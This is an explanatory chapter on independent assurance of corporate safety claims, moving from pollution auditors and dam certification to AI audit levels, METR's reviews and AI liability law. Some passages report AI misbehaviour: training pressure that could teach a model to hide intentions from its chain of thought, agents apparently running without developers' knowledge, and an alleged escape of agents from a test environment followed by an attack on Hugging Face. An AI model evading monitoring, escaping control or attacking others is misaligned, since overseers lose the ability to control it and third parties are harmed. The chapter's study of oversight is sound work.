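The IAASB's guide assumes that the company responsible for the information will often hire the practitioner itself. A practitioner who depends on the company for next year's fee may be lenient. A field experiment in India shows how serious this leniency can be.

Gujarat, an industrial state in the west of the country, required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly split 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before, and for the other they made four changes:

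- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors reported many readings just under the limit, which suggests that they chose passing numbers rather than making measurement errors.

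Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not just from better auditors. Plants in the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters. The effect was modest, but it came from changing who hired, paid and checked the auditors, with no change to the pollution limits.

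A simple calculation shows why the changes would work. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a plant that would keep it for five more years unless it reported a violation. Reporting one honestly would cost the auditor 50 in lost business. A false report has a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost 500, so lying costs only 10 on average. If someone other than the plant assigns the auditors, they no longer lose future business by being honest. If repeat measurements also raise the chance of exposure to 20%, lying costs 100 on average, which is more than the auditor would gain from a bribe of 50.

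The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved less if nobody had been checking the auditors. Pollution is also unusually easy to audit because a second technician can test the same chimney a few weeks later, whereas nobody can repeat a measurement of whether managers listened to an engineer's concerns.

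### The certificate at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The mud killed 270 people, many of them workers in a canteen below the dam. Four months earlier, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable.

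The engineers' own calculations gave reason for doubt. A dam's factor of safety is the strength holding it up divided by the load pushing it towards collapse, so the dam fails if the factor drops below 1. The engineers had calculated a factor of about 1.09 for the case where the wet waste suddenly lost strength and behaved like a liquid, but experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues by email that he expected the dam to fail the test and Vale to press them to sign anyway. The emails emerged after the disaster. Brazilian prosecutors allege that another engineering firm had refused to certify the dam and lost the work. They charged employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

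The declaration replaced an uncomfortable calculation with one reassuring word. If it had given the 1.09 next to the recommended 1.3, the regulator or the workers' union could have asked why the engineers considered that enough. Brumadinho is one case, and it is famous because the dam collapsed, so it can't show how often certificates are wrong. But the pressures were much like those in Gujarat, where auditors also risked losing clients.

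### Four levels of assurance for AI

There are no agreed grades of assurance yet for AI developers' safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 work on verifiable claims, now works at AVERI, an AI auditing organisation. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that could audit AI developers, so they stand to benefit if developers want more audits.

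| Level | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | A conclusion the auditor could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; limited internal information | The company's statements are true | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, months | More of the model's internal outputs, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure |
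| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | Nobody has found an unknown way to cheat or compromised the supply of chips | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

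The conclusion at AAL-1 has the same negative form as limited assurance and the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues also call AAL-1 limited assurance, but acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count it as an audit because the auditor takes so much on trust. At this level, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not ones that take sophisticated elicitation, and can't detect deliberate concealment.

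Accountants move from limited to reasonable assurance mainly by doing more work, whereas AI auditors move up these levels partly by allowing for more dishonesty from the company. At AAL-2 the auditor could find that the company had published only its best test results, and at AAL-3 that it had trained a large model in secret. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side expects the other to cheat.

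Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly while a riskier model is in use inside the company, just as an injury rate can leave out a foundry the company bought partway through the year. Conclusions can also go out of date quickly. If the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool a week after the audit, the auditor's report no longer describes the system in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that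 the conclusion lapse when one of those conditions changes.

### What access has added so far

METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in 2025, shows how an outsider with access can correct a mistake that a reader could not. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

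The same review was far from an audit in the accountants' sense. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't rule out much. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models.

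An appendix to METR's March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 states that Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and a general right to veto publication. Anthropic allowed publication, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

A company's veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared. In its later review of the automated research argument, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the company's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that veto rights don't prevent criticism. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

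### One assessment of four companies

METR got better terms for its next project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
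2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

The assessment covered the companies' most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they planned to release them. METR tentatively plans to repeat it in late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a company look much more promising for this kind of risk than examining one model at its release. That makes sense for a danger that arises inside a company, because a model may do months of internal work before its public release.

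METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of the procedure. A company could leave without public notice at any time before approving the use of its information. The companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

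The silent exit is probably the most serious of these. Suppose ten companies join such an assessment and four have serious problems. If three of those four leave after seeing their private reports, the public report will show problems at one company in seven instead of four in ten. Readers of METR's report can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR allowed silent exits because companies are more willing to join if they can back out. That may be a reasonable compromise in a first trial, but a permanent scheme would need to publish the list of participants at the start.

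METR states on its research page that it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to models. This removes the fee that corrupted the Gujarat auditors, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the design of the assessment and smaller decisions.

Most evaluation reports have disclosed much less about such terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form with six headings: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process (including how the auditors were chosen and who paid them), and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, giving each heading 0 for no information,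 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. No report scored more than 1 for access or integrity. Of the 20 reports, 13 gave no information about access and 17 gave none about integrity. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, so a report could get full marks by explaining that nobody independent had reviewed it.

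### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to put in a document. METR has tried this on a small scale by having a researcher spend several weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

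Outsiders can check fairly easily whether an evaluator has started work or a company has appointed an auditor, but the value of either depends on the terms. An embedded evaluator who can read internal messages but can't publish anything would help the company find its mistakes but give the public little reason for confidence. An external auditor whom the company selects, pays and can replace would be in the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment. The most useful early evidence would be the contracts, or at least a public summary of what the evaluators may see, what they may publish and who can dismiss them.

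### Secrecy, cost and expertise

AI developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy of a model's weights could run the model without safeguards, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry trade secrets between them. Companies planning a merger manage similar risks by letting a small team examine a competitor's confidential files on condition that its members stay out of commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting auditors work only on the developer's premises or its monitored computers. Software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights also exists, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

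Secrecy limits what the public can learn, even if the auditor sees everything. The full report might go to the company's board and perhaps a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary. Readers of the summary have to trust the auditor, so they need to know more about its independence than if they could check the evidence themselves.

Cost looks like a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. Those sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A young company with one product might be unable to afford them, which is a reason to match the level of assurance to the danger.

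A shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the developers or own shares in them. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, but including them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest. The Gujarat reforms are also difficult to copy when only a few organisations can do the work. Random assignment does little if there are only two qualified auditors and a developer can refuse to readmit one after a disagreement. A central fund and repeat tests by a second team would be easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an adverse conclusion, which would discourage refusals.

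### Whether audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, raised a more fundamental objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often can't examine what people care about, so they examine the company's system for managing it. The company then arranges its work to produce the records auditors want. The audit reassures people, but it may have little to do with whether the company is safe. In Texas City, staff signed off safety tasks they hadn't done, and an auditor who checked only the signatures would have missed this.

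One aim of the revised EU reporting standards, according to a Council of the EU document, is to reduce the risk that assurance providers unintentionally encourage companies to report unnecessary information. An extra paragraph is little trouble for an assurer and may protect it from criticism, but readers then have to search a longer report for the injury rate.

Power's objection applies strongly to assurance on policies and procedures, but less to assurance that tests results directly. The technicians in Gujarat measured what came out of the chimney, so paperwork could not change their readings. Similarly, an AI auditor can rerun a developer's tests on the model it sells, or try to get past the model's safeguards, before reading the developer's policy documents. Some risks leave nothing to measure until it is too late to prevent harm, so auditors will still have to examine procedures. They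 can do this by picking a few decisions, such as the last three model releases, and asking the people involved what happened.

Someone also has to check the auditors. A regulator could work with a company to plant a known fault, such as a missing injury case or a disabled filter, without telling the auditor, and count how often auditors find such faults. Readers have reason to believe clean reports from an auditor that finds nine out of ten planted faults, but little reason to believe those from an auditor that finds one in ten, however carefully it followed the standard.

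## When the law penalises a false or vague claim

An auditor can refuse to sign a misleading report, but only a court or regulator can penalise the company for publishing it. The threat of a penalty should make companies more truthful, but it could also make them vaguer, because American judges tend to hold companies liable for false figures but not for vague boasts.

### What a shareholder has to prove

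The main American rule against misleading investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and shareholders have used it against sustainability reports as well as accounts. A shareholder has to show three things about the statement:

1. It was false, or it was misleading because of what it left out.
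2. It was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
3. The company knew it was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was.

The shareholder also has to have relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Suppose the manufacturer publishes an injury rate of 1.2 when its managers know the true rate is 1.9. If investors care about the difference, that could be fraud. If the clerk lost some forms and nobody noticed, the published rate is just as wrong, but there was no intent to deceive.

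"Safety is our first priority" usually fails the second test because courts treat it as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A judge can dismiss a case on this ground before the shareholders see any of the company's internal documents, so the case may end without anyone finding out whether the company believed what it wrote. Courts also assume that readers discount vague praise, which the experiments by Thaler and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

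Saying nothing is even safer. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, just by staying silent on a subject. A company can violate it by telling a half-truth, such as describing its new machine guards in a way that implies injuries are falling when they are rising.

An opinion can be misleading too. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect even a sincere belief to have some basis. An AI developer that writes "we believe the risk is very low" could mislead investors in the same way if it had barely tested the model.

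### Cigna and Massey

The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules of Medicare, the American health programme for older people. In January 2016, after repeated warnings, the government suspended Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. The share price fell and shareholders sued. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case. It described Cigna's statements as generic and thought that no reasonable investor would have relied on them as assurances of compliance. Cigna had also described the rules as complex, which made its statements sound more cautious.

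Massey Energy, a coal company, reported its rate of injuries that kept workers off the job for at least a day, and claimed that the rate compared well with the industry average. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the reported rates were false and that Massey had hidden its real safety record. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million.

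Massey settled, so no court decided whether its rates were false. But federal investigators found that it kept two sets of books, recording some hazards in its internal production reports and leaving them out of the official safety log. The cases also differ in much more than wording. The other company temporarily lost the right to enrol customers, whereas 29 men died at Massey, and those deaths might make any judge less inclined to end a case early.

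The criminal trial of Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, is a closer comparison because it involved the same disaster. Prosecutors charged him over a statement to shareholders that Massey did not "condone any violation" of mine-safety rules and strove to comply with them. In 2015 the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards but acquitted him of the charges about the statement. Juries don't give reasons, but a company's claim that it strives to comply is hard to prove false.

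### Whether liability rewards vagueness

These cases suggest that a company's lawyers should remove numbers from its reports and keep vague descriptions. A simple calculation shows when that advice is right. Suppose a company gains 10 if investors believe it is very safe, and 6 from a vague claim, which persuades only some of them. A fraud judgment costs the company 100, and a suit over an honest mistake costs it 50.

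| | Publish "1.2" | Write "injuries are rare" |
|---|---|---|
| True rate is 1.2 | 10, less a 2% chance of a suit over a mistake = 9 | 6, less a 1% chance of a judgment = 5 |
| True rate is 1.9 | 10, less a 30% chance of a judgment = −20 | 6, less a 1% chance of a judgment = 5 |

Liability leads the company with the bad rate to make a vague claim, but the company with the good rate still gains by publishing its rate. Without liability, both would report 1.2, and investors would have no reason to believe either. The law therefore makes a published rate more credible by making it riskier to lie. If investors gave more credit to vague claims, or if honest mistakes were more likely to end in court, the company with the good rate might choose vagueness too.

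Some evidence supports the lawyers' advice. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied 827 American class actions over disclosure and found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. The study doesn't show that they replaced numbers with vague prose, and companies that have just been sued may behave differently from other companies.

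Liability may not be the main cause of vague reporting. Lin, Shen and colleagues found that boilerplate was growing across 30 countries, and shareholders sue much less often in most of them than in the United States. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, so a listed company can usually publish a specific emissions target at little legal risk.

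A general claim can also become risky when it implies something specific. After the explosion at Texas City, BP told investors about a new safety management system for its operations. Shareholders who sued after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by a contractor, alleged that the system didn't cover contractors' rigs. In 2012 a judge let claims about this go ahead. BP could have avoided the dispute by stating which rigs the system covered.

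Regulators can also pursue companies over their sustainability reports. The SEC alleged that Vale, the owner of the dam at Brumadinho, had misled investors by claiming that 100% of its dams were certified stable and that it followed the "strictest international practices". The SEC relied on both the percentage and the second claim, which was close to puffery. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case.

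If courts abolished the puffery defence, any serious accident could become a fraud case, because almost every company praises its own safety. Shareholders would then be suing over bad management rather than lies. The court in Cigna made much the same point.

### Europe's rule against vague green claims

The European Union has restricted vague environmental claims. Directive 2024/825 adds several practices to the list that EU consumer law bans in all circumstances, and countries must apply the new rules from 27 September 2026. The rules ban generic environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless the company can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim. A company can prove this with the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national ecolabel or top performance under EU law.

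| Claim | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "Climate-friendly packaging" | Banned without recognised proof |
| "100% of the energy used to make this packaging comes from renewable sources" | Allowed if it is true |
| "Climate-neutral" product, because the company bought carbon offsets | Banned |
| "Climate neutral by 2040" | Misleading without a detailed public plan, measurable targets with dates, and regular checks by an independent expert |

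A company can avoid the ban on generic claims by giving the details clearly in the same advertisement or on the same package. This gives it a reason to replace an adjective with a checkable claim, whereas puffery doctrine gives it a reason to keep the adjective. The rule for future performance requires more than a checkable claim. If Kingfisher used its 20% target, which Moussa and colleagues classified as hard, to sell to consumers today, it would also need a published plan and an outside checker.

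The directive covers only what companies tell consumers, and its ban on generic claims applies only to environmental ones. A company can still legally write "Safety is our first priority" in a report to investors. Companies might also remove a green claim without replacing it, which would make advertising more accurate but give consumers no more information.

Each country's authorities and courts enforce the directive through national law. By mid-November 2026 the new rules had applied for less than eight weeks, so courts have had little time to decide how much detail makes a claim specific. Older consumer law already prohibited some vague claims. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that 15 of 19 environmental statements by the airline KLM were misleading, partly because they were so general. The contrast with American law is also weaker in advertising than in securities law, because the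 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long advised companies not to make unqualified claims of general environmental benefit.

A second EU proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have explicit environmental claims verified before using them. Negotiations stopped in June 2025, when the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. No such duty is in force, so most companies can still publish a specific claim without prior verification and defend it later.

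### What a benefit corporation tells its shareholders

Anthropic and the main business of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in the company's charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

Delaware requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement has to include:

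- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective factual information based on those standards
- an assessment of how well the company has met the objectives

Delaware's reporting rules require indicators as well as narrative, but the board chooses the indicators. An AI developer could leave safety tests out of its report and measure its benefit to humanity by the number of teachers who use its chatbot. Delaware doesn't require a company to publish the report or have it verified by an outsider, though the company's charter can. Many other states require benefit corporations to publish an annual report that uses a third party's standard.

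Anthropic has existed since 2021, so its shareholders should already have received at least two of these statements. OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025, so its first is due by October 2027. The public has no right to see either company's statements. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Users or neighbours harmed by the company can't sue under this law.

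### False claims about AI products

Existing law works fairly well when a company lies about a simple fact. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges over their claims about using AI. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that it used their data in its AI models when it did not. The SEC could establish this without judging how intelligent the models were.

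Regulators can also readily challenge accuracy figures. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado agreed to an order barring it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

A settlement in Texas made an indicator easier to check. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor substantiate them. A doctor could then ask which errors counted as severe, which matters much more than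 how low the advertised rate is.

These cases concern products that investors or customers had already paid for. If a company understates the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon, the people at risk may never have bought anything from the developer, and nobody can test the claim by waiting for the harm to happen.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at this gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

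California's SB 53 bars the developers it covers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about their management of that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about how they follow their frameworks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the law's exemption for a statement "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

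A statement must meet both parts of the exemption. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, after testing only a version that refuses to discuss pathogens. Its executives might sincerely believe the claim, which would usually protect them under Rule 10b-5. Under SB 53 they would also have to show that it was reasonable to rely on that test. The exemption would still cover a developer that made an honest mistake after careful testing, and it probably should if the state wants developers to keep publishing their reasoning.

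The penalty is much weaker than the prohibition. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation for a large developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption before the bill passed.

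Catastrophic risk also has a narrow meaning, roughly the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Any penalty for a false statement about a less serious danger has to come from another law. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

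In the comments on the LessWrong guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers disagreed about whether the ban might lead developers to say less about catastrophic risk. One pointed out that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another replied that those reasons could get stronger. The required reports partly address this concern, because a developer can't comply by staying silent. It can still comply with rather general prose, though, since SB 53 lets it choose its own thresholds and tests.

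An outsider may never learn that a statement was false, so the law relies partly on employees to report it. SB 53 protects certain staff who report that a large developer has misled people about its framework or isn't complying with it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about what a developer's own framework meant. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

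OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. But OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies and its experts' judgement, so compliance was difficult to check even under its own reading of the rule.

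Critics disputed that the text was ambiguous. Whichever side is right, an ambiguous framework helps its author in a dispute like this. SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, which makes breaking them riskier but also gives the company a reason to write vaguer promises that are harder to break. Requiring developers to publish any new interpretation before they rely on it would reduce that advantage.

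The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of mid-November 2026, no finding on the Midas Project's complaint and no penalty under SB 53 appeared to be public. The complaint therefore remains an allegation, but the lack of a public finding doesn't clear OpenAI, because prosecutors often investigate for months without announcing it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

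New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation praised an earlier version of the act because it would have required developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 is closer to California's SB 53. In the EU, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

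| Law | Main reporting duties | Main recipients | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents | The public, with incidents reported to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
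| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documentation and, for the most advanced models, a safety framework and model report | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the EU code, a developer has to give more of the argument behind a safety claim. Its model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. These are close to the falsifying conditions that Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any of the three reports they scored. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

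EU law also treats omissions more strictly than Rule 10b-5 does. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer could therefore be fined for a vague answer given to avoid a false one, whereas under Rule 10b-5 the vague answer would often be safer. The Commission gained these powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026.

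Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, while California has regulated the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, signed in September 2026, that create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential. From 2029, nobody may carry out an audit covered by the laws without registering, and auditors may not check their own earlier work. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But according to one, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, which gives companies a reason to commission one and perhaps also to look for a lenient auditor.

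### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's largest case so far over AI safety claims relies mainly on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on its experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

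The complaint is based on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. To prove deception under the unfair competition law, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be misled. It doesn't need to prove an intent to deceive or find an investor who lost money. The state may have used this law because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody.

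The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court may count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. The penalty for each defendant in the OpenAI case would be $25,000 if a court counted ten misleading statements by the company, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million people who saw them.

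OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Other suits use similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026), and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In November four advocacy groups filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs such as these groups have to show under this law that they lost money or property.

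OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This monitoring would produce records that a court could compare with a developer's public statements.

Those records will matter in California's suit too. OpenAI could argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are puffery, as Cigna did about its statements on compliance policies. The state will have a stronger case if it can point to a specific promise, such as that a person would watch every test, and to a log showing that nobody was watching.

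## How AI developers' public safety claims fare when checked

Few of the safety claims AI developers publish will ever reach a court, but researchers and campaign groups have checked many more by auditing documents claim by claim, comparing pledges with later conduct, and grading whole companies. Most developers do badly in these checks. However, the checks rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a poor result may mean that a company is careless or only that it has disclosed little.

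### One claim at a time

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field rubric to test whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) passed.

Three problems caused most of the failures. These invented examples show how they differ:

| Problem | Example | What a checker would still need |
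|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "Our model robustly refuses dangerous requests" | The meaning of "robustly" and "dangerous" |
| Incomplete protocol | "Our model refused 99% of dangerous requests" | The number of requests and attempts, and the rule for marking answers |
| No access to the test | "Our model refused 495 of the 500 requests in our private test, with one attempt at each" | The requests and the model |

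A developer could solve the first two problems by adding a few sentences. The third is harder to solve because some test questions are too dangerous to publish. Developers that share such questions in confidence with a government institute get no credit under Chaudhury's test, so the share of claims that outsiders could check is probably higher than 21%.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%, and a different choice of documents could change the result further.

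A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, also found weak support for safety claims. It used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

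The 38.1% and Chaudhury's 21% measure different things, because a claim can have good support in a document without giving readers enough information to reproduce it. Many developers who post on Hugging Face are also much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and their cards may be much shorter. Both audits measured support rather than truth, so neither shows how many of the claims are false.

### From a test score to a safety conclusion

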